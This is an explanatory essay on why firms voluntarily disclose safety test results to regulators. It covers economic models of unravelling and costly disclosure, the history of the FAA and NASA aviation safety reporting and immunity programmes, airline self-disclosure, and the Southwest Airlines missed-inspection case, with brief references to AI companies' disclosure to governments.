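# Voluntary disclosure of safety tests to regulators when no law compels it

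## Why a firm would show a regulator its safety tests

Companies that make aircraft, medicines, chemicals, software and cars usually know more about the safety of their products than the officials who oversee them. The law requires them to share some of what they know. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company testing a new drug to report in writing any serious and unexpected adverse reaction, and any finding in laboratory animals that suggests a significant risk to people (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010, *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*). Officials get other information only through voluntary disclosure, which is when a firm or one of its employees gives safety information to a government body without a legal duty to do so.

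A firm with a good test result has an obvious reason to show it. According to a well-known argument in economics, nearly all firms will disclose their results, even those with bad results, which seem to have no reason to. Economists understand fairly well why this doesn't happen in practice, and their explanations are a good guide to what a government can do when firms don't disclose.

### Test results, incident reports and access

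People use "sharing safety information" to mean three things. A test result is what a firm found when it examined its own product, such as in a crash test or a toxicity study. An incident report describes something that went wrong, or nearly did, while the product was in use. Access means the firm hands over the product, or lets government officials into its facilities, so that they can run their own tests.

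A firm has different degrees of control over what a regulator learns from tests, incidents and access. It chooses which tests to run and, unless it has a duty to disclose them, which results to show. Accidents are not planned, and other people may have witnessed them, so the firm can keep an incident hidden only if nobody else talks. If it gives officials access, it must decide to do so before anyone knows what they will find, and it cannot later withhold an unwelcome finding from them. It can still negotiate over who else is told. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside evaluators working inside artificial intelligence (AI) companies, describes options ranging from publishing nothing to detailed and continuing public reports. Publishing nothing may make developers more willing to let evaluators in, but it also removes any public pressure to fix what the evaluators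 find.

Many voluntary arrangements are backed by a law that would apply if voluntary disclosure failed, such as a duty to report, a power to demand information, or a penalty for the underlying fault. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the state, unlike a private auditor, can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas enforced by criminal sanctions. A firm that volunteers a bad result under such a law may only be choosing the timing and terms of a disclosure it expects to have to make anyway. Its disclosure is less voluntary than the same disclosure by a firm that nobody could have forced to make it.

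### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with boxes of apples. A box contains between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may not lie, but may be vague or say nothing. A seller who promises "at least six" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven could have charged more by promising seven. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the seller's words allow, and the seller, expecting this, states the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result, which economists call unravelling, for a salesman whose customers expect any information he withholds to be unfavourable.

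Suppose a regulator takes the buyer's place. Firms have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer products, and each firm knows its own score. The regulator gives a firm that publishes its score credit for that score, and gives each silent firm credit for the average score of all silent firms. Credit means whatever the firm wants from the regulator, such as quicker approval or fewer inspections.

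If every firm stays silent, the regulator assumes each has the average score of 50. A firm with a score of 80 gains 30 points by publishing, and every other firm above 50 also gains, so they all publish. The firms still silent now have scores from 0 to 50, so the regulator assumes each has 25. A firm with 40, which benefited from silence when the assumed score was 50, now does better to publish, as does every other firm above 25. The average among silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and keeps halving.

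If the firms below some score *t* stay silent, their average score is *t*/2. A firm just under *t* gets *t*/2 by staying silent and almost *t* by disclosing, so it discloses. This holds for every *t* above zero, so in equilibrium every firm discloses except possibly one with a score of exactly 0, which gets the same result either way.

Grossman asked what a law requiring disclosure would add to a law against lying. Under his assumptions it adds nothing, even when the seller is a monopolist. He assumed that anyone can check the seller's statement at no cost, that the seller knows the quality and buyers know this, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when the seller says nothing. He contrasted the weight of a diamond, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Safety tests fall somewhere between. A regulator with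 its own engineers can read a test report that would baffle a customer, but a score means little to them unless they also know how the firm ran the test.

Unravelling also needs somebody who can reward the firms that disclose or make life harder for the ones that don't. A buyer who thinks badly of a silent seller pays less, but a regulator with the same opinion of a silent firm may have no decision to make about that firm's product, and then the opinion does the firm no harm.

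### When disclosure is costly, or some firms have nothing to disclose

Suppose first that disclosing takes up lawyers' time or causes trouble with the regulator, and that a firm considers this as bad as losing 10 points. The firm then discloses only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score the regulator would assume if it stayed silent. The process starts as before but stops while some firms are still silent.

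| Round | Credit for silence, free disclosure | Firms still silent | Credit for silence, disclosure costs 10 | Firms still silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | below 50 | 50 | below 60 |
| 2 | 25 | below 25 | 30 | below 40 |
| 3 | 12.5 | below 12.5 | 20 | below 30 |
| 4 | 6.25 | below 6.25 | 15 | below 25 |
| End | 0 | none | 10 | below 20 |

Disclosure stops at the score *t* where a firm is indifferent between publishing, which brings it *t* − 10, and staying silent, which brings it *t*/2. The two are equal when *t* = 20, so the lowest-scoring fifth of firms stay silent. The regulator knows this and credits each of them with 10 points, which is their average score.

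The other break in the argument is more serious. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the firm's share price without hurting its future earnings. Disclosure costs can't explain this, but outsiders' uncertainty about whether the managers have the information can.

Take 200 firms, and suppose the regulator believes that half of them have never run the test. The 100 tested firms have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one firm to each point. The regulator knows nothing about the 100 untested firms and expects 50 from each. Disclosure is free again. If the tested firms below *t* keep quiet, there are *t* of them with an average of *t*/2, and they sit in the same silent crowd as the untested. The average of that crowd is

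(100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*).

A firm with a score of exactly *t* must be indifferent between publishing and hiding, so *t* equals that average. Multiplying out gives 100*t* + *t*² = 5,000 + *t*²/2, which simplifies to *t*² + 200*t* − 10,000 = 0. The positive solution is *t* = −100 + √20,000, which is about 41.4.

So about 41 of the 100 tested firms hide their results, and the regulator credits each of them with 41 points when their true average is about 21. Polinsky and Shavell describe such firms as riding on the coattails of those that don't know their own risk. Even if the regulator believes that only one firm in ten is untested, tested firms that score below about 24 still stay silent. If half are untested and disclosure also costs 10 points, the threshold rises to about 52, and most tested firms stay silent.

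If firms stay silent because disclosure is costly, a government can lower the cost, and meanwhile it has a fair idea of what kind of firms are silent. If they stay silent because the regulator cannot tell whether they have tested, lowering the cost does not solve the problem, and the regulator has to find out which firms have tested.

Outside events sometimes lead a firm to disclose. Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, noted that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may disclose what they know to show that things are less bad than investors fear, which reveals that they had the information all along. In the example, if a widely reported accident lowers the score credited to silent firms to 30, a firm that has withheld a score of 35 now gains by publishing it.

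### Do people distrust silence enough?

This reasoning assumes that the regulator draws the right conclusion when a firm discloses nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested that assumption with a simple laboratory game. A sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acts on whatever was disclosed, if anything. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed, to distinguish mistaken beliefs from careless choices.

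Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were correct on average. Receivers' actions closely followed their stated beliefs, but many receivers believed that undisclosed information was better than it was, so withholding it worked for senders.

Suppose that disclosure is free and every firm has a score, but the regulator with the 100-point scale credits silent firms with 10 points more than their true average. The firm that is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent then has a score of *t* = *t*/2 + 10, so *t* is again 20. The 10 extra points keep as many firms silent as a 10-point disclosure cost does. If the regulator infers nothing from silence and keeps crediting silent firms with 50, half of all firms stay silent.

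Jin and colleagues found this shortage of scepticism among receivers who got no repeated feedback. The result is therefore more likely to apply to an official looking at a new kind of product for the first time than to an inspector who has dealt with the same manufacturers for twenty years and has seen what eventually came out about those that disclosed nothing.

Real disclosure also tends to be partial, whereas the example reduces safety to a single score. Partial disclosure would not fool Grossman's buyers, who read every vague or incomplete statement as the worst case it allows. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that real sellers do get away with it. Producers of healthier food tend to volunteer nutrition labels while makers of worse food often do not, and AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks while under-reporting safety risks. In the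 paper's experiment, people chose whether to delegate decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing only accuracy, one of two quality measures, helped people avoid the poor systems, enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But when both measures were shown, participants handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, which suggests that a receiver can have the full facts and still act on them poorly. The experimenters chose what the labels showed, so the results are evidence about how people use partial information, but little evidence about how self-interested firms would select it.

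### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

If some firms still withhold their test results, the natural response is to require disclosure. But this may discourage firms from testing, because a firm that must publish whatever it finds has less reason to look. Polinsky and Shavell worked out this objection formally.

In the example with untested firms, a firm that tests under voluntary disclosure can publish a score above 41 and withhold one below it. This gives it about 58.6 points on average, while a firm that does not test gets 41.4. Testing is therefore worth about 17 points, and firms will pay for a test that costs less than that. If every tested firm must publish, the regulator can conclude that a silent firm has not tested, and gives it 50. A tested firm gets its true score, which also averages 50, so testing no longer brings any gain. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model,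 the gain shrinks but does not disappear, because a firm that knows its risk can set a better price. It shrinks for the same two reasons: the firm can no longer withhold bad results, and the regulator no longer suspects an untested firm of hiding them.

The paper concludes that either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes fuller use of the tests firms run, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more of them. I would not rely heavily on this to defend voluntary reporting to regulators.

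In the model, the extra tests help consumers only when the results are good, because firms still hide bad results, which are mostly what a safety regulator wants to see. But the model also omits a benefit of testing, because it doesn't let firms find a fault and fix it without telling anyone.

Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to gather information, and that a duty to disclose is socially desirable for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* argues in response that such a duty no longer gives the best outcome when owners already know more than buyers before they investigate. This assumption seems to fit the firms discussed here better, since manufacturers usually have some idea of how a test will go.

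Polinsky and Shavell accept in principle that a duty to test would solve the problem. If the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, they argue, it should also make firms disclose what they find. But they doubt that regulators know enough to regulate testing that well. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one, and not for the durability of the brake cables. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not test how toxic the smoke is. A duty to test covers only the hazards that officials thought of when they wrote it. Those may be most of the hazards of a familiar product, but for a new one, the tests a firm chooses to run matter more, and a duty to disclose the results can discourage the firm from running them.

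### What a firm risks by disclosing

The ten-point cost in the example stands for several real risks to the firm. The most obvious is enforcement, since a regulator who receives a bad result may open an investigation or order a recall. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that an AI company can limit damage to its public reputation by publishing only summaries, but cannot remove the risk that regulators will find its practices concerning. Details of safeguards can also reveal weak points to attackers.

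The threat of lawsuits gives a firm reasons both to disclose its tests and to withhold them. A test report that reaches a regulator may later help a plaintiff prove that the firm knew of a danger. But withholding results also carries a legal risk, and Polinsky and Shavell cite litigation over nondisclosure by makers of drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco. They also find that a firm can have a motive to publish bad news under strict liability, where it pays for the harm its product does however careful it was. Customers who know of a risk can take precautions, which reduces the harm the firm has to pay for.

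When rivals can learn from a safety warning, the most advanced firms may be the least likely to give one, whereas in Grossman's market the best sellers disclose first. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets defenders prepare, but a competitor may infer from it that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. The laboratory warns only if its benefit from doing so exceeds the burden of reporting plus the expected loss from that pursuit. Laboratories with the most valuable lead have the most to lose, so they withhold more often.

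Ding finds that paying laboratories to report can produce more warnings but also make each one more likely to prompt a rival to pursue what it describes. Adding a confidential channel can sharply reduce the pursuit that each public warning provokes. These findings are theoretical, with no data on how real laboratories behave, but they give a reason why a firm might tell a regulator privately what it would not publish, if it trusts the regulator to keep the secret.

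Disclosure can also delay a launch, because a firm that shows officials a worrying result beforehand invites questions. While the firm answers them, a competitor that disclosed nothing can be selling its product.

### What to ask of each case

A firm's promise to share "information" with a regulator may cover test results, incidents or access, and may let the firm choose what to share. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one AI developer promised to inform governments about dangerous capabilities but kept discretion over what to tell them.

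A firm may show its safety tests to the agency that can punish it or to a neutral recipient, a body that takes reports but cannot punish those who make them. A neutral recipient removes much of the fear of enforcement, but it also has less to offer the firm in return for a good result.

Immunity and liability shields can protect those who disclose. Immunity is a promise, within stated limits, not to use a report to punish the person or firm that made it, as in the schemes for aviation staff. A liability shield is a law that protects firms from lawsuits or antitrust claims over information they share. Each reduces a particular risk, but neither helps much if the firm is mainly worried about a competitor.

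A firm that stays silent may face a legal backstop or a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is a party other than the regulator, such as a scientific journal or a large buyer, that refuses something of value to firms that do not disclose. Where there is neither, as may happen when AI companies let a government test their models purely by agreement, a firm can keep a bad result to itself and lose nothing.

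## Aviation incident reports and the promise of immunity

Airline pilots who make a mistake that nobody else notices are in the same position. They can stay silent without it counting against them, because on most days most pilots have nothing to report. For about fifty years the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has tried to get them to report these mistakes anyway, mainly by promising immunity and having another agency receive the reports. The resulting reports come mostly from individual employees, whose interests can differ sharply from their airlines'.

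### TWA Flight 514 and the near miss before it

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that altitude was safe. The aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place, at night, and had narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *ASRS*, the crew discovered the error after landing and reported it to their company's new internal reporting programme. United then warned all its pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) is more critical of the regulator. It says United had told the FAA that the wording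 of approach clearances confused some of its crews, and the FAA did not know what to do with the information. If so, United had volunteered what it knew, and the warning failed because nobody at the FAA had the job of acting on it.

### The scheme the FAA ran itself

The FAA had already tried immunity once, promising from 1968 not to punish pilots who reported near collisions in the air, but it withdrew the promise at the end of 1971. According to the FAA's own chronology, quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007), the agency saw no need to continue because later data only confirmed the first year's findings. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes instead that the number of reports collapsed after the immunity ended, and that the FAA gave up the programme because it was learning nothing useful. Many participants also believed that the agency had manipulated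 their data or left it out. Whatever the FAA's motives, pilots had learned that it could take back a promise of immunity once it had the data it wanted.

Five months after the TWA crash, the FAA tried again. Its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975) offered generous terms. If anyone involved in an incident reported it within five days, the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved, except in cases of reckless operation, crime, gross negligence, wilful misconduct or an accident. But reports went to an office at FAA headquarters, so pilots had to confess by name to the agency that could suspend their licences. Reporters could ask in writing for anonymity, but the FAA promised it only as far as the law allowed.

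AOPA says the FAA's scheme received no reports in its first six months. Eisenbraun cites testimony that reporting rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that the FAA had received at least a few. Either way, the scheme had failed, and the Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union, told the FAA that the system would work only if someone else received the reports.

The FAA turned to NASA, a research agency that could not punish pilots and already had scientists studying human error in flight. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, a review of its first quarter of operation, records 1,464 reports and 130 bulletins warning of possible hazards.

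This is unusually good evidence for the value of a neutral recipient, because the immunity hardly changed. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), the basic time limit was still five days, the waiver still covered everyone involved, and the exceptions were much the same. The main differences were that reports went to NASA and that NASA routinely removed the names from all of them, normally within two days. The comparison is imperfect because the FAA had also persuaded the main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners to recommend the system to their members, and had agreed to keep airline names and aircraft models out of the database. Still, the promise of immunity can't explain the jump in reports, since pilots already had it in 1975 and did not use it.

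### What happens to a report

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude, and reports it to NASA on a form, online or on paper. Part of the form is a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA processes the report. NASA stamps it with the date and time, and two analysts screen it within five working days. If it points to a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid or a confusing chart, they send an alert without names to whoever can fix the problem. They group the report with any others of the same event and may telephone the pilot for more detail. Then they return the strip to the pilot, remove everything else that could identify anyone, and destroy the original.

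NASA leaves the names in only two kinds of report. It passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents.

The returned strip is useful to the pilot because the FAA may hear about the altitude error from somebody else, perhaps the controller who saw it on radar. At that point there are two separate protections, which Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, calls use immunity and transactional immunity. Most arguments about the system are about transactional immunity.

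Use immunity concerns the report. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except information about accidents or crimes. Transactional immunity concerns the penalty. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current version of Advisory Circular 00-46, says that the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but will impose no fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

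- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot lacks the competence or qualifications to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

If a controller reports a pilot's error to the FAA on the second day and the pilot reports it to NASA on the eighth, the FAA waives the fine and licence suspension but keeps the finding on record. A second violation within five years of that finding would bring a penalty even if the pilot reported it. If nobody else noticed the error, the pilot doesn't need the waiver, because the FAA doesn't learn who the pilot was.

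The ban on using reports is a regulation, but the waiver is in a circular that states that it does not have the force of law. The FAA says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

### How many people report

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. Eisenbraun puts the late-1970s total at about 5,500 a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives a total of about 32,000 a year by 1997. NASA's briefing gives exact counts for recent years.

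| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2017 | 94,302 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2021 | 85,541 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

In April 2026, the system's fiftieth anniversary, NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gave a total of over 2.3 million reports, with generally more than 10,000 now arriving each month. Of the 8,846 received in February 2026, a slower month, airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302, air traffic controllers 266 and mechanics 260.

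Part of this growth comes from airlines' own reporting programmes, which can now forward copies of reports to NASA electronically, so a pilot who reports only to the company may still add to NASA's count. NASA issues fewer alerts per report than it once did, down from roughly one for every 11 reports in the system's first three months to one for every 246 in February 2026. This may be because many of the later reports describe hazards that the authorities already know about, though NASA may also have become more selective about issuing alerts.

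### Reporting to the employer

The ASRS waiver binds only the FAA, so an airline that learns of a pilot's mistake some other way can still discipline the pilot. Because NASA removes the names, nobody can use an ASRS report to retrain the person who wrote it. The Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which began at American Airlines in 1994, addresses both problems. Its reports come from employees, as in ASRS, which distinguishes it from the programs under which airlines disclose their own violations and pool flight data.

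Each Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) rests on a written agreement between an airline, the FAA and usually a union. A committee with one representative from each reviews the reports and decides by consensus, which the FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002) defines as the voluntary agreement of every member. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA generally takes no action against the employee, though the committee may recommend steps such as extra training. Corporate Compliance Insights notes that an employee whose report is rejected could face enforcement. The committee excludes reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification.

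The need for consensus does not let the union block enforcement. Under the FAA's *AC 120-66A* (2000), if the members could not agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's representative decided what to do. In that case, with limited exceptions, the agency could not use the report itself as evidence.

ASAP treats a report more leniently when it is the only evidence that anything happened. Earlier versions of the programme set strict deadlines for reports. The FAA's *AC 120-66C* (2020) gives the committee discretion over late ones, and *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* quotes FAA guidance that timeliness does not matter for "sole-source" reports, where the event is known only from the employee's own account. The deadline is meant to catch people who report an event only after learning that somebody noticed it. A pilot who makes a late report about something nobody else knows about is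 not doing that, and rejecting the report would only discourage other pilots from reporting.

In ASAP, pilots give their names to a committee that includes both their employer and their regulator. No neutral party receives the reports, so pilots have to rely on the agreement and on their union's seat on the committee. This had worked well enough by the end of 2008 for more than 70 operators to run nearly 170 such programmes, according to AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009). But by then the pilot programmes at four airlines had ended.

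### When the agreements lapsed

Delta's programme stopped in November 2006, after a disagreement with the Air Line Pilots Association. The programmes at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. The FAA had designed ASAP in the 1990s as an experiment, so each agreement expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all signed a renewal.

All four disputes were about whether, and when, an airline could punish a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report. NBC DFW reported that the pilots' union at American accused the company of using the programme to discipline captains for inadvertent lapses, and wanted the agreement to include stronger job protection. American's flight safety manager said the company wanted to renew the programme. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Regrets American Airlines’ Safety Program Demise* (2008) noted that the two sides were negotiating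 a labour contract at the time. Because the programme needed both sides' signatures, it was an obvious thing to bargain over.

It is hard to say how much information was lost, because AeroSafety World gives no count of the reports that pilots would otherwise have filed. It cites an estimate by the Flight Safety Foundation and others that about 98 percent of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties, but it gives no basis for the number, which is best read as a strong opinion. Pilots at the four airlines could still report to NASA and get the FAA's waiver. The airlines lost more, since they no longer had a protected way for their own pilots to tell them about mistakes or a committee to arrange the retraining. Other staff were not necessarily affected. American opened a new ASAP for more than 18,000 flight attendants in January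 2009, while its pilots still had none.

Delta was the first airline to return. On 28 January 2009 it announced a revised programme modelled on the one at Northwest Airlines, with which it had merged three months earlier. Comair and US Airways still had no programmes for pilots in February. American and its union restored their programme on 27 March. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) credited the FAA with keeping pressure on both sides. The FAA could not force anyone to sign, but it had a clear interest in the reports, and its officials had publicly urged the remaining airlines to follow Delta.

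William Voss, head of the Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the two-year renewal because it made the programmes too easy to derail. American's safety manager agreed and thought the problems would probably not have arisen without it. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, disagreed, arguing that the programmes depend on trust, which new managers and union officials have to rebuild. Kay has a point, but a fixed expiry date also gives either side a regular opportunity to withhold safety reports over an unrelated dispute.

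In 2008 Comair's pilots also learned that their agreement did not bind the courts. In August 2006 a Comair jet had tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In the litigation that followed, a federal judge upheld an order to release Comair's ASAP reports, reasoning that Congress could have made such reports confidential but never had. NASA is less exposed to such orders because it has destroyed the originals and kept no names. An ASAP committee needs to know who the reporter is, so its files are more useful to lawyers.

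Congress also strengthened the programme later, through a provision of a 2018 law. Under it, an employee's report is presumed valid under ASAP, so others in the organisation can see it, with a disclaimer, before the committee has reviewed it. The FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information* reproduces the provision.

### What self-selected reports cannot show

The ASRS database contains only reports that people chose to submit. In its case for confidential reporting, NASA itself warns that these reports are not a representative sample of what happens in the air, although people sometimes treat them as one.

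Suppose pilots make 1,000 altitude errors in a year and report 10 percent of them, so NASA receives 100 reports. The next year, better training cuts errors to 800, but a publicity campaign raises the share reported to 15 percent. NASA now receives 120 reports, a fifth more than before, even though errors fell by a fifth. Voluntary reports alone can't distinguish this from a real deterioration, because they don't show how many errors went unreported. Dividing by the number of flights doesn't help, because the number of reports still depends on the unknown share of errors that pilots report.

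Who reports depends heavily on which protections are available. Controllers sent about 44 percent of ASRS reports in the late 1970s, but 3 percent in February 2026. They still make and see mistakes, but they now have their own action programme, and the FAA's circular excludes controllers covered by that programme from the ASRS waiver. The drop in their share of ASRS reports is therefore not evidence that air traffic control has improved.

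NASA also does not check whether the reports are true. Reynard, who directed ASRS, explains that analysts may telephone the reporter but may not contact anyone else to confirm or refute the story. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20 percent of reports enter the database, so a researcher who searches it sees only what NASA's analysts selected from the incidents people chose to report.

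NASA once tried to get real rates from a regular survey instead. A survey can produce rates because the people running it choose whom to ask. *Aviation Safety*, a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, records that NASA expected the survey to become permanent and to track how often events occurred, but that the project never got that far and was curtailed in January 2007.

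None of this matters much when the question is whether a particular hazard exists. Eisenbraun describes a moonless night near Las Vegas when controllers cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report NASA had received, and two were enough to identify the hazard. After NASA passed the problem on, the FAA changed its procedures there. The reports also explained how the danger arose, which accident investigators often cannot find out because the pilots are dead or have been advised not to admit anything. Reynard says that more than 70 percent of ASRS reports describe human errors, often the reporter's own.

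### Does immunity protect bad pilots?

The best-documented attack on the system came from Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, who announced in March 1979 that he would end the waiver of penalties while keeping the reports anonymous. According to figures Bond gave Congress, cited by Eisenbraun, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and the waiver blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they thought they might have come close to a violation. Bond added that the FAA learned almost nothing new from the reports.

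John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw the FAA, reviewed the blocked cases and found that immunity alone explained fewer of them than it appeared to. In about 28 percent of them, the FAA had failed to ask NASA within the 45 days then allowed whether anyone had filed a report. He blamed the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40 percent. If those shares apply to Bond's 116 cases, immunity alone accounts for about 37 in two years. The aviation organisations admitted that some pilots abused the waiver, but said that this was a small drawback compared with the value of the information.

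Their usual defence was that without immunity the reports would not exist. This seems right for use immunity, and close to decisive, because when the FAA agrees not to use a report it would otherwise never have received, it gives up no case it could have brought. The defence is weaker for the waiver, which matters only when the FAA has learned of the violation from someone else. The agency then gives up a penalty it could have imposed in exchange for the pilot's explanation, which may or may not be useful.

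Bond and his critics disagreed on the central question of how many reports depended on the waiver. Bond pointed out that observers or other third parties, who presumably had no penalty to fear, had filed six in ten of the reports involving human error. His critics replied that pilots often can't tell whether they have broken a rule, and would stop reporting doubtful cases without the waiver. They could also point to what had happened to the near-collision programme.

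The compromise gave Bond much of what he wanted. From July 1979, the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1979) limited the waiver to inadvertent violations by the person who filed the report, who had to prove that they had filed it. Anyone the FAA had found in violation since the programme began in 1975 was ineligible, though the agency later relaxed this rule to cover only the previous five years, as it still does. Filing a report would not stop an investigation. In exchange, the FAA made the ban on using reports for enforcement a regulation.

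Eisenbraun feared that reporting would fall or change in character, but the number of reports did not fall over the longer run. ASRS had received about 17,000 by mid-1979, and Reynard gives a total of more than 297,000 after some nineteen years. That is roughly 17,500 a year after the change, three times the earlier rate. Air traffic grew over the same period and more people heard of the system, so this does not prove that the lost immunity had no effect. But pilots clearly did not need the blanket waiver to report. Reynard thought that keeping it would eventually have led to the loss of both the waiver and the system itself. He also thought that a reporting system might conceivably succeed with no waiver at all, but not without use immunity. Nobody has tested whether one could succeed with no waiver, because the FAA has never removed it completely.

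The critics' remaining objection is fairly narrow. A careless pilot caught by somebody else can escape a penalty once every five years, though the finding stays on record. The waiver does not cover a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose, but NASA will not report the act to the FAA unless it was a crime, so the FAA may never learn of it if nobody else saw it.

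## Airlines that report their own violations and share flight data

A pilot's report usually concerns one mistake on one flight. When an airline breaks a safety rule, the fault may lie in its maintenance system and affect dozens of aircraft, and the FAA can fine it heavily. For more than thirty years, the FAA has offered to waive the fine if the airline reports the violation and fixes the cause, a deal similar to the one it offers pilots. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* traces the offer to a 1992 FAA circular. Many airlines also share data recorded on their flights. These programmes have given the FAA a lot of information, but in two well-documented cases it had a warning and did too little about it.

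### The terms of the bargain

The FAA sets out the current terms in an advisory circular, the FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2024). It accepts a report that meets five conditions:

- The airline told the FAA within 24 hours of detecting the violation, and before the FAA learned of it some other way.
- The violation was neither reckless nor intentional.
- The violation does not cast doubt on the airline's qualifications to operate.
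- The airline acted at once to stop it.
- The airline has a "comprehensive fix", or is developing one, to prevent a repeat. This must include a timetable and a later audit by the airline to check that the fix works.

If the airline then completes the fix, the FAA takes no action against it. The FAA also keeps the report from the public under 14 CFR Part 193, a regulation that protects voluntarily submitted safety information. Under an FAA order (2006), any other government agency must agree in writing to protect the reports before seeing them.

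If the FAA rejects the report, it can use all of it as evidence against the airline, so an airline has to consider how likely rejection is. Suppose a violation carries a $1 million fine, and the airline thinks the FAA has a one in ten chance of discovering it. Saying nothing costs $100,000 on average. Disclosing costs nothing if the FAA accepts the report and $1 million if it doesn't, so the airline does better to disclose only if it is more than 90 percent sure of acceptance. If the chance of discovery were one in two, that threshold would fall to 50 percent.

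The example shows why inspections matter to a voluntary programme, though it leaves out the cost of the fix and any extra penalty for concealment. An agency that inspects often can be strict about which reports it accepts, but one that seldom inspects has to accept nearly all of them, or airlines will have little reason to send any.

### Southwest's missed inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order about a type of aircraft, that required airlines to inspect older 737s for fuselage cracks. Once an aircraft had made 35,000 flights, airlines had to inspect it every 4,500 flights.

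On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed some of these inspections. Calvin Scovel, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation (DOT), later investigated at the request of Congress. Scovel (2008) reported in *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA’s Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* that 46 aircraft had made 61,224 flights in violation of the directive over a period of up to nine months. He estimated that they had carried 6 million passengers.

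The next day, Southwest told its principal maintenance inspector, the FAA official who supervised the agency's oversight of the airline's maintenance. Southwest then had a duty to ground the aircraft, and the inspector was responsible for making sure it did. Instead, he allowed the aircraft to keep flying and encouraged Southwest to file a formal disclosure, which would spare it a fine.

Southwest filed the disclosure on 19 March and stated that it was now complying with the directive, but some of the aircraft kept flying until 23 March. They made 1,451 flights after Southwest first told the FAA, and several landed more than once at airports where mechanics could have inspected them. When the airline inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

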